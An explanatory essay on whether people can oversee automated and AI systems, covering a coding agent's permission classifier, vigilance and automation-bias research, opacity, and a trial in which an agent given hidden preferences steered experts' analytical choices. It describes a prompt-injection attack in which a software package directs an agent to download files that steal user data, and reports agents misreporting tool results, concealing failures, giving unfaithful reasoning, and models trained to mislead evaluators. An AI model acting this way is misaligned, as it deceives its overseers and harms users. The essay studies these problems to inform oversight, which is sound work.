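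Some of the users Vorwerck interviewed divide the work similarly, letting the classifier handle routine commands but keeping control of messages to other people, where tone and relationships matter. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. In these cases, one mistake can do serious harm, and there are few enough actions for a person to read them properly.

### Who oversees the automatic check?

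The main objection is that somebody must still oversee the check. Bainbridge raised the same problem with alarms. A user who no longer sees prompts cannot catch the commands that the classifier misses. Because the classifier and the agent are both Claude models, they may also make the same mistakes, such as misreading a vague request as permission to delete something.

Supporters of automatic checks reply that overseeing a check is easier than approving every action. Engineers can test a check by planting dangerous commands, counting how many get through and fixing the weaknesses, without watching for a rare failure as it happens. IAEA guidance calls for regular tests of reactor protection systems, from the sensors to the equipment they trigger. The agency's design rules require experts independent of the designers and suppliers to assess any computers used in these systems.

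Engineers also plan for the protection system to fail. The IAEA requires at least two independent and different means of shutting down a reactor. Its *Criteria for diverse actuation systems for nuclear power plants* (2018) covers backup systems for when one fault disables the whole protection system. A US NRC rule requires equipment that can start the emergency water supply and is different in kind from the normal shutdown system. Using a second copy of the same classifier to check a coding agent would not meet this standard.

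In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant prompts don't work, but points out that the check still missed 11% of the planted commands. He describes an attack in which a software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files before running a routine test, and the download steals the user's data. Willison doubts that any classifier could reliably stop this, because the command looks like a normal part of the job. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. This safeguard would still work if the classifier made a mistake, because the agent couldn't leak a password it had no access to.

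The handover is also less dangerous here than in an aircraft. When the classifier returns a decision to the user, the agent can wait. If the agent is running where nobody can answer, the session ends. The user may need several minutes to understand what the agent was doing, but usually nothing gets worse in the meantime.

The hardest part of the objection is who sets the limits. MCAS passed certification because neither Boeing nor the regulator had properly examined what one false sensor reading could do to a crew. Tests of an automatic check can likewise miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Ordinary users are not obviously better at setting limits, since many of the rules they wrote for Claude Code allowed almost any command. Auto mode suspends those broad rules, so if a user keeps the default settings, Anthropic mostly decides what the agent may do.

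## Can people keep watch over a machine that rarely fails?

The testers in Anthropic's study stopped fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. Psychologists first measured this kind of decline in the 1940s and have since tested pilots, doctors and many students. How well these people kept watch depended heavily on how often something went wrong and what else they had to do.

### Mackworth's clock test

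The wartime radar operators who prompted Mackworth's research searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard. But according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a 1993 report by the US National Research Council, they missed more and more signals as a patrol went on, and submarines got past them.

Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank white face, one step a second, and reported whenever it skipped a step. According to Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, it skipped 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every 100 movements. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour, then more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. Later experimenters found this decline, called the vigilance decrement, in many other tasks, usually with at least half of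 the loss in the first 15 minutes.

Even people who have just started watching may miss many signals. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of vigilance research, presents results from three laboratories in which people detected roughly 67% to 85% of signals at first and roughly 50% to 75% by the end.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Volunteers who rested for half an hour after their first half-hour on the task recovered completely. Another group did worse overall because they were also waiting for a telephone message. When it came, an hour into the session, it encouraged them to try harder, and they improved sharply. The interruption probably helped more than the encouragement. He told another group to be on high alert whenever an aircraft on a second display entered a supposed danger zone, but this made no difference.

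### Why rare signals are easy to miss

People can report fewer signals without becoming less able to see them. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up around 1963, separates a watcher's sensitivity from their criterion. Sensitivity is how well they can tell signals from everything else, and the criterion is how much evidence they require before reporting one. A watcher with a stricter criterion misses more signals but also raises fewer false alarms.

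In many vigilance experiments, false alarms fell along with detections, which suggests that people adopted a stricter criterion for reporting a signal. *The vigilance decrement* describes an experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) in which people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and were asked to report any row in which one disk was slightly larger. Such rows made up between 2% and 36% of the total. The more common they were, the more often people reported one, whether or not it was there. Over the session, people's ability to distinguish these rows from the others held steady, but they became slightly more reluctant to report one.

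Other researchers have found real falls in sensitivity, especially when events come quickly, and the dispute continues. A watcher may also stop looking. *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (2026) uses eye movements to distinguish these two states.

Reluctance can be a reasonable response to experience. Suppose that one of 1,000 items is dangerous, and that a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous items and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. On average:

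dangerous items stopped: 1 × 0.80 = 0.8

safe items stopped: 999 × 0.05 = about 50

share of stops that are justified: 0.8 ÷ 50.8 = about 1.6%

Only about one stop in 63 is justified. Each unjustified stop may cause a delay or a complaint, whereas a missed danger may go unnoticed for months, so the reviewer learns to stop less often. The table shows the effect of changing only the criterion, assuming the theory's usual bell-shaped curves.

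| Safe items wrongly stopped | Dangerous items caught | Stops that are justified |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 56% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 27% | 21% |

In the last row, the reviewer misses nearly three-quarters of the dangerous items, and most stops are still mistakes. The same problem affects alarms. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) argue that designers often set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The alarm then goes off falsely so often that people ignore it.

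Experiments have found that people searching for an object are more likely to miss it when it rarely appears. In 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

Specialists show the same effect. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a breast clinic's normal work over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists read the same mammograms as a single set, half of them with cancer, they missed 12%, though knowing that they were in a test may have made them more careful.

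### Watching while doing something else

Many overseers have other work to do while they watch, which Mackworth's volunteers mostly did not. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel while an automatic routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

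The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a high or a low level, and alternated between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability detected about 33% of the routine's failures, compared with about 82% in the alternating group. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

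This is good evidence that the participants could see the failures but were paying attention to something else. It is weaker evidence about how people monitor machines that rarely fail, because even the more reliable routine missed about one malfunction in eight.

In *Automation*, Skitka reports a study she published with Mosier and Burdick in 1999 that directly compared people with and without an automated aid. Eighty students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave false instructions for another six. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

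| Average result per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the six events the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| False instructions followed, out of six | 3.92 (65%) | Not applicable |
| Correct responses, out of 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The aid improved the overall score. Each student gave about 11 more correct responses when it was right and about six fewer when it was wrong. If each mistake the aid caused did twice as much harm as one it prevented, the students would have been better off without it.

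On average, they estimated that the aid announced about 81% of events, when the true figure was 94%. They already believed it could fail, so warning them of this would have added little.

Professional pilots have made similar mistakes. In a test described in Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), a warning display falsely announced an engine fire during simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other signs of an engine fire. Almost all of them shut down the engine anyway, although they said afterwards that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire.

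### Automation bias in medicine

Doctors also follow bad advice from automated systems, although experienced doctors do so less often. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

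In a larger experiment, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Without AI advice, the clinicians diagnosed 73% correctly. A standard AI model raised their accuracy by about three percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by about 11.

Training in the use of AI does not prevent the problem. In a randomised trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Doctors who received error-free advice from a language model scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases scored 73%.

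Errors were far more common in these trials than they would be in a tool that a hospital kept using, so the trials show that wrong advice can mislead a doctor, but not how much harm this does in normal practice. The best evidence on normal practice suggests that AI helps overall. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to screen mammograms found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the usual system of two readers. The radiologists may still have missed many of the AI's mistakes, but a good enough tool can improve the overall result.

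### Taking over, and losing the skill to do it

A person who notices a failure may then have to do the machine's job. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that recommends decisions, helped people choose and then failed. People took longer to decide after the failure if the automation had left them with poor situation awareness. Those who had kept more control lost less of that awareness. Endsley and Kiris attributed the loss mainly to people passively receiving the answer instead of working it out.

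In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber tested how well 30 people took over when automation failed. The participants recovered worst when the automation had been carrying out the actions for them. The experiment was too short for anyone to lose a long-practised skill, so some of the difficulty of taking over can arise even in people whose skills are intact.

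Practice does help. De Winter and Hancock cite an experiment in which 24 people repeatedly took over from a self-driving car when an object blocked their lane, and gradually learned to change lanes instead of slamming on the brakes. But they warn that skill at one task may not transfer to another, and can even make someone worse at it. A driver who has practised for a blocked lane may be no better prepared for a faulty steering system.

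Evidence that skills fade over months or years is more recent. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This partly contradicts Bainbridge, who expected manual skill to deteriorate as well.

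In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had begun using AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

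If AI caused the whole difference, the doctors were missing adenomas in about six of every 100 patients they examined without it. But the study had no comparison group of centres that never adopted AI. Changes in the patients or the workload may explain some of the fall, and three months is a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have searched less actively because they were used to the machine pointing things out, which would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

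Mitchell and colleagues conclude from such research that "oversight degrades the overseer". The colonoscopy results make this plausible for doctors who use AI routinely, but nobody has measured the same decline in people who supervise AI agents. The pilots' results suggest that some skills last much longer than others.

### Which countermeasures have worked?

Training works better when people experience an aid's failures than when they only hear about them. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only told that it could be wrong. The first group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but some people still followed a false one.

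In a further experiment, Skitka and her colleagues tested whether training, reminders to verify the aid's instructions, or a second crew member would reduce automation bias. Training people about the bias reduced the number of false instructions they followed, but they missed just as many events when the aid gave no alert. Crews of two did no better than people working alone.

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded that simple practice cannot overcome complacency and that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. The partial successes of training are compatible with these conclusions. Training can reduce errors, but an organisation shouldn't expect it to eliminate them.

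Students made fewer errors when Skitka's team told them they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance, but when Mosier, Skitka and Heers put similar demands on professional pilots, it had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whether or not the researchers had told them they were accountable. They may simply have been more careful people, so it is unclear whether an employer can make people feel accountable. The pilots also tended to "remember" warning signs that had never appeared, so asking overseers to explain their decisions afterwards may not reveal what they checked.

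Planting test cases makes apparent dangers less rare. Suppose a manager adds 19 harmless items that look dangerous to the 1,000 items in the earlier example. The reviewer, who still catches 80% of dangerous items, stops 16 of the 20 real and planted dangers, along with the 50 safe items. About 24% of stops are justified, instead of 1.6%, so the reviewer has less reason to become reluctant to stop items.

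In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues tested a related method, interrupting a search for rare targets with short periods in which targets were common and people got immediate feedback. This kept people's threshold for reporting a target at a good level when targets became rare again, which several other methods had failed to do. Earlier vigilance experiments had also shown that people who trained with frequent signals did better later, even when signals became rare. The drawback is more false alarms, since Baddeley and Colquhoun found that both detections and false alarms rise when signals become more common.

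Shortening the watch is the remedy with the longest record of success, starting with Mackworth's half-hour rest. Jenkins (1958) found that even a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents, but did not test this. Rotation should suit airport luggage screening, where each bag can be judged separately. It is less suitable for monitoring a chemical plant or an AI agent on a long task, because a rested newcomer must first work out what has been happening.

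### Is complacency a mistake?

Some researchers doubt that "complacency" explains anything. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove that someone was watching too little. A person with several tasks has to divide their attention, and should look less often at whatever seldom goes wrong. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal watcher would look, then show that the person looked less often. Dekker and Hollnagel objected in 2004 that the word merely relabels the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

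In Skitka's simulation, a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds and then reset itself. If steering takes up so much of someone's attention that they can check the gauge only every 20 seconds, they will miss half of these events even if they never skip a check. Whether 20 seconds is too long depends on how often the gauge goes into the red and how much a miss matters.

People monitored well when they had nothing else to do, which supports this view. Other results are harder to explain as sensible trade-offs. Skitka's students who had a computer to help with the gauges did not steer significantly better than those without one, so any attention they saved apparently brought little benefit elsewhere. The pilots who shut down an engine because of a single message broke a rule that they endorsed afterwards.

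A person can also make a choice that is reasonable for them but bad for everyone else. In the table of 1,000 items, moving from the first row to the second spares the reviewer about 170 wrong stops for every additional dangerous item missed. If a wrong stop takes a minute, this is worthwhile only when a missed danger does less harm than losing about three hours of work. A reviewer whose manager counts only the minutes will make the change even if one missed danger could destroy a company's records. Telling that reviewer to pay more attention would be pointless, because the manager rewards the behaviour. The manager would have to count missed dangers too, which planted cases make possible.

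### Where human watching is good enough

People can watch a machine reasonably well in short sessions when watching is their main job, problems are fairly common, and they soon learn whether they were right. They can also check a particular output well if they have independent information and time to use it, as an experienced radiologist may. An organisation should not rely on someone who has other work to catch a failure that occurs once in thousands of cases. Training and accountability may improve that person's chances, but no experiment described here shows that they help enough to justify relying on that person.

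Most of this evidence comes from simulations lasting a few hours, with far more failures than a good system would have. A field trial could change the conclusion. Overseers would do their normal work for months while researchers planted harmless failures about as rarely as real ones occur. If the overseers caught nine in ten without stopping many safe actions, they would deserve the same credit that the handbook on protection layers gives an operator who responds to a clear alarm. Such rare failures would require a very large trial, which probably only a company with many overseers could run.

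## Does it matter that the overseer cannot see why an AI system acted?

A radiologist who doubts an AI reading of a scan can look at the scan. Many people who oversee AI have no independent evidence like this and must judge an output partly by the reasons given for it. Opacity is then a problem, because the overseer cannot tell from the system why it produced the output. But people have long supervised machines they did not fully understand, and some did it well.

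### From steam valves to neural networks

The operator of a chemical plant may know little about the software that runs it, but knows how heat and liquids behave. Suppose a computer is using steam to warm 100 kilograms of water a minute by 20 degrees. Warming a kilogram of water by one degree takes about 4.2 kilojoules, and a kilogram of steam gives up about 2,200 kilojoules as it condenses:

heat needed: 100 × 20 × 4.2 = 8,400 kilojoules a minute

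steam needed: 8,400 ÷ 2,200 = about 3.8 kilograms a minute

If the meter shows 6 kilograms of steam a minute, steam or heat is escaping, or an instrument is wrong. The operator can work this out without knowing why the computer opened the valve so far, because physics limits what a correct answer can be.

Airline pilots have a harder job when the automation has many modes. A flight management system can follow a programmed route, hold a rate of climb or keep to a target speed, and the same control may have different effects in different modes. *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter in a textbook on human error, defines a mode error as an action that would be right in one mode but is taken while the machine is in another. Typing a password with caps lock on is an everyday example.

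*Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* (Sarter and Woods, 1993) reports a survey of 135 Boeing 737-300 pilots. About two-thirds agreed that the aircraft's automation still sometimes surprised them, and 45% agreed that it had modes and features they did not understand. In one incident, a crew had programmed a cruising altitude of 31,000 feet and did not enter the new altitude when air traffic control told them to level off at 29,000. At the point where the aircraft should have begun its descent, it flew on level and slowed from 280 to 190 knots before the crew worked out why.

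Pilots also reported 28 cases in which the system changed mode without a command. For example, if a pilot set a rate of climb too high to maintain a safe speed, the system would switch to a mode that protected the speed, and the rate of climb could change dramatically.

Sarter and Woods next tested 20 pilots in a simulator, 14 of whom had considerable experience on the aircraft. Most did well on routine tasks such as changing the route. But when asked how they would abandon a take-off at 40 knots, 16 did not mention disconnecting the automatic throttles. At that speed, the system would have pushed the throttles forward again after the pilot pulled them back.

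In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) list questions pilots asked about their automation, including "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" They found that surprises were most likely when the system acted without an immediate instruction, the pilot misunderstood how it worked, and the displays gave weak feedback. Crews usually discovered the misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour, which could leave little time to recover.

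These surprises have a remedy in principle. Engineers wrote the rules for changing modes, so an instructor can teach those rules and a better display can show each change. Decision Research's *Detecting and Mitigating Automation Surprise* adds that pilots do not need to know the underlying engineering, as long as they know how the system interacts with its environment.

The developers of a large neural network set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good enough, rather than write its rules themselves. They can inspect every number, but this does not show them why the network recommended one treatment over another.

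Researchers can recover part of the explanation. In 2025, Anthropic traced how one of its Claude models added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network approximated the answer while another computed the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model instead described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Anthropic said that such tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, and that analysing even a short prompt took a few hours of human work.

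| Overseer | Where an explanation could come from | How the overseer can check an action |
|---|---|---|
| Plant operator | Physics, and rules that engineers wrote | Compare the readings with what physics allows |
| Pilot | Rules that engineers wrote, which the pilot may not know | Watch the mode display and the aircraft's path |
| Person reviewing a neural network's output | Partial research findings, usually too late to help | Test the output, redo the work or find outside evidence |

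Machines have therefore puzzled their overseers before, but the overseer of an AI system may have no expert to ask. Bainbridge argued that if a person must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and work at a pace that the person can follow. An autopilot could meet that requirement with a better display, but nobody yet knows how to meet it fully for a large neural network.

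### Can good results make up for missing reasons?

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often use treatments without knowing why they work. They prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, because they had evidence that it was effective. On this view, a hospital should ask how accurate an AI system is for its own patients, and should not reject an accurate system just because nobody can explain it.

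The best-known counterexample also comes from medicine. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model consisted of rules that people could read, and one rule classed patients with asthma as lower risk. This was true in the records, but only because hospitals had sent those patients straight to intensive care. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home.

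A neural network had made more accurate predictions, but the researchers decided it was too risky to use. It had learned from the same records and might have picked up the same pattern, or others nobody had thought of. Testing it on more records would not have exposed the problem, because asthma patients did well in those too. Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described the case with colleagues in 2015.

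London could reply that a careful trial on new patients would probably have revealed the error, but a doctor who read the rule could catch it before any patient was harmed. Knowing the system's reasons is therefore most useful when the tests share a flaw with the training data, or when testing would be dangerous. It matters less when an overseer can quickly check each output against an independent fact, as the plant operator can.

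### Why AI agents are harder to check

Some answers, such as a completed sudoku, are easy to check however the system found them. Long reports and computer programs are harder to check because they can contain many separate mistakes and often have no single correct version to compare them with. Mitchell and colleagues point out that older AI systems usually gave the overseer one prediction or risk score to judge, whereas modern ones produce long, open-ended outputs. These may include fabricated facts written as fluently as the rest.

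Tests help with code, but only for the cases somebody thought to test. Suppose an agent writes a program that calculates refunds. The program passes 50 tests on ordinary orders but pays too much when a customer used a discount code and returned only half of the order. To catch the error, a reviewer would have to think of that combination or follow the calculation line by line. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. The developers also treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

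An AI agent gives the overseer much more to check. It chooses tools, sends them instructions, reads the results and revises its plan, sometimes while exchanging messages with other agents. Suppose an agent takes 300 steps in 20 minutes, and a reviewer needs 30 seconds to understand each one. Reading them all would take two and a half hours. If the reviewer reads only 20 steps, chosen at random, and one of the 300 is harmful, the chance of seeing it is about 7%.

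The reviewer may turn to the agent's own summary, but this can be wrong too. Mitchell and colleagues cite cases in which agents misreported tool results, concealed failures or gave reasons that had not driven their actions. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this last problem by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, but the result shows that a readable chain of reasoning can leave out what most influenced the answer.

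Mitchell and colleagues suggest comparing an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. Employers could also give the agent a task it cannot complete, such as summarising a file they have deleted, and see whether it reports that it failed. Neither check requires anyone to understand the network, and a machine can do much of the comparison.

Their central claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer", extends the older worry about fading skills to judgment. Beginners who delegate work to an agent may never learn to look for evidence and question conclusions. Even experienced programmers may rely on the agent too much in an unfamiliar programming language. As their understanding weakens, overseers depend more on the agent's explanations, which are also hard for them to judge.

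Nobody has yet measured this decline in people who supervise agents. The feedback loop that Mitchell and colleagues warn about has better evidence, because training on human approval can make mistakes harder to see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval, then gave evaluators a few minutes to judge each answer. The training made the models no better at the tasks, but evaluators accepted their wrong answers more often.

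### Do explanations help?

One response is to build systems that show their reasons. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this approach in experiments with 3,800 people, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw only its predictions, while others also saw how it calculated them from features such as the number of bathrooms.

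People who saw a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at judging when to follow its advice, and they were worse at correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had overloaded the participants. A person can therefore understand how a system works and still fail to notice when it is wrong.

Explanations can also make wrong answers more persuasive. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the sentiment of reviews and answer logic questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results. Adding explanations did not improve results further, but it made people more likely to accept the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

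Such an effect could raise a team's score while making its oversight worse, because the overseer's job is to reject wrong answers. Suppose an AI system gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and explanations raise the share of both right and wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 90%. People then accept 72 of the right answers instead of 64, but they reject only two of the wrong ones instead of four.

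Explanations help when they make an answer easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes and an AI system that suggested which exit was correct. In hard mazes, an explanation that highlighted the route let people see at once whether the suggestion worked, and they followed fewer wrong suggestions. In easy mazes, where people could quickly check the exit themselves, the explanation made little difference. A hiring system that lists "communication skills" as its reason for rejecting someone gives the recruiter no comparable way to check the decision.

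The largest review of people working with AI is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), in which Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but about a quarter of a standard deviation worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI explained its answers made no significant difference.

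How well people and an AI did together depended largely on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%, evidently because people too often overruled the AI when it was right. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, but together they reached 90% because the people knew enough to recognise which of the AI's answers to reject.

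Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses in decision tasks and signs of gains in tasks that involved creating something, though few experiments had tested the second kind. Most of the experiments predate today's AI systems. They also measured average accuracy, whereas an organisation may keep an overseer mainly to prevent a few very harmful errors. A team with slightly lower average accuracy could still be safer if the person stops those errors, but the review provides no evidence that people do this.

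A later trial found a similar limit with a more capable model. Ethan Goh and colleagues (2025) asked 92 doctors to decide how to care for simulated patients. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those with only their usual resources, but no better than GPT-4 alone.

### The coin-flip trial

All these experiments used tasks with right answers, but much professional work requires choosing between reasonable options. In October 2026, Anthropic published *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*, which reports a trial of what happens when an AI agent has a preference about such choices. The paper describes the usual assumption that the agent writes the code and runs the numbers while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

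In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 analysts experienced in estimating cause and effect from data to evaluate a fictional farming cooperative's programme of subsidised advice for farmers. The analysts had to recommend whether to extend the programme to every farm or end it. They worked for about an hour with Claude Code, the coding agent whose permission prompts Anthropic studied separately.

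The cooperative's board wanted to see a rise in productivity of about 3% to 4%, but did not say how to measure productivity. The analysts had to decide that and several other things themselves. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Crop yield per unit of operating cost |
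| Method of comparison | Compare farms' results, adjusting for differences between them | Compare how farms changed over time |
| Farms to cover | Only those that enrolled | All members |
| Weight of each farm | The same for every farm | More for farms that produce more |
| Recommendation | Extend the programme | End it |

Such choices can determine whether the programme is judged a success. Suppose the advice leads farmers to use more fertiliser, which raises yields per hectare by 6% and costs per hectare by 5%. Productivity has risen by 6% if measured by land, well above the board's threshold, but by only about 1% if measured by cost (1.06 ÷ 1.05 ≈ 1.01), which counts as a failure. The land measure suits a cooperative that is short of land, and the cost measure suits one that is short of money.

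For each analyst and each decision, the researchers flipped a virtual coin to choose which option the agent would favour. In hidden instructions, they told the agent to make the best honest case for that option. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers also told it not to falsify data and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned preference, and none guessed.

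On the first four decisions, the analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. A coin flip had set the agent's preference, so they would have matched it about 50% of the time if the agent had had no influence. In other words, about 86% of analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative, a difference of 72 percentage points.

Analysts who had already taken a side switched in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed with them, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed. But most analysts had not yet taken a position when the agent gave its view. In 39% of decisions, the analyst neither stated a view nor asked about alternatives.

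The agent's assigned preference on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, of about 17 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. By then, however, the earlier choices had already strongly influenced the recommendation. In an unplanned analysis, the agent's preferences on the first four decisions correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the programme, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

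Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, some almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any of their answers.

The analysts may have sincerely adopted the arguments, and people who find a reason convincing do not always say where it came from. Experts also underestimate outside influence when no AI is involved. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students manipulated asking prices for houses. The prices swayed both groups equally, but the students admitted this while the estate agents largely denied it.

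The trial had one task, with invented data, and the analysts were new to farming. Just under a third had two years' experience or less. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. They had also told the agent to argue for one side, so an ordinary agent might have less influence. But ordinary agents also favor certain options. KIberblick reports that the agent chose the same five options in 91% of runs when the researchers assigned it no preferences.

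### Why agreement still matters when nobody is wrong

The 86% figure is not an error rate. People in the automation-bias experiments followed wrong advice, but the analysts here made a defensible choice whether they accepted the agent's case for measuring yield per hectare or its case for the alternative. Herdagdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definition of relying too much on AI assumes a right answer, so it cannot be applied to these decisions.

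Accepting the agent's view might even have been sensible. If two options are equally good, an analyst loses nothing by taking the one the agent has offered to carry out. The agent also seems to have improved the technical work. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports serious flaws in 6% of the analyses done with the agent and 55% of those done without it. This comparison is weak because only 11 people worked without the agent, and 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026) reports that they had chosen to do so. Still, this evidence would give an organisation little reason to take the agent away from its analysts.

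The agreement matters because other people treat an expert's signature as evidence of an independent judgment. Suppose 100 analysts at different organisations each choose between two reasonable methods. If they decided separately and split about 50-50, anyone comparing their reports would see that the question was open. If they all used an agent that favoured the same method, and followed it as often as in the trial, about 86 would choose that method. A reader might take this as strong support for the method, when nearly all of it came from one source.

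A single analysis can hide how much its result depends on the analyst's choices. In a 2018 study by Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 teams analysed the same data to find out whether football referees gave more red cards to players with dark skin. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not, largely because they had made different reasonable choices. If every team had used the same AI agent, they might all have agreed, but the question would have been no more settled.

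Turner, who writes about data analysis, worries about work that looks sound but depends on choices its author barely considered. A reviewer who looks only for mistakes will not notice this problem, since each report may contain none. Before putting his name to an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain why each choice suits the question and how the conclusion would change under the alternatives.

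The trial also shows a limit of asking an AI system for its reasons. The agent gave honest arguments that the analysts could follow, but those arguments did not reveal that a coin flip had determined which option it favoured. An ordinary agent's preferences come from its training, and users cannot see that origin either. An overseer can therefore receive a good reason for an option and still not know why the system chose to present it.

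Overseers can reduce this influence without understanding the network. They can write down which way they lean before asking the agent, and ask it for the best case for each option. Mitchell and colleagues recommend similar steps, but acknowledge early evidence that people may dislike systems designed to reduce their reliance on AI. The steps also take time, and they only help if the analyst notices that there is a choice to make. In a separate study of Claude Code, Anthropic found that people generally decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. All four of the cooperative's analytical choices could easily pass as decisions about how to do the work, which an analyst might leave to the agent.

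### Helping people judge work beyond their ability

Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people judge work they could not evaluate alone. Some methods divide the work into parts that a person can check. Others use a second AI system to look for mistakes, or have two systems argue for opposite answers and a person decide between them.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this last method, called debate, in 2024. They asked people questions about stories those people had not read. Two AI models that had read the story argued for different answers and supported their arguments with quotations, which software checked against the text. The people chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. They could judge the debate without knowing the story because when one model made a false claim, the other had something specific to attack.

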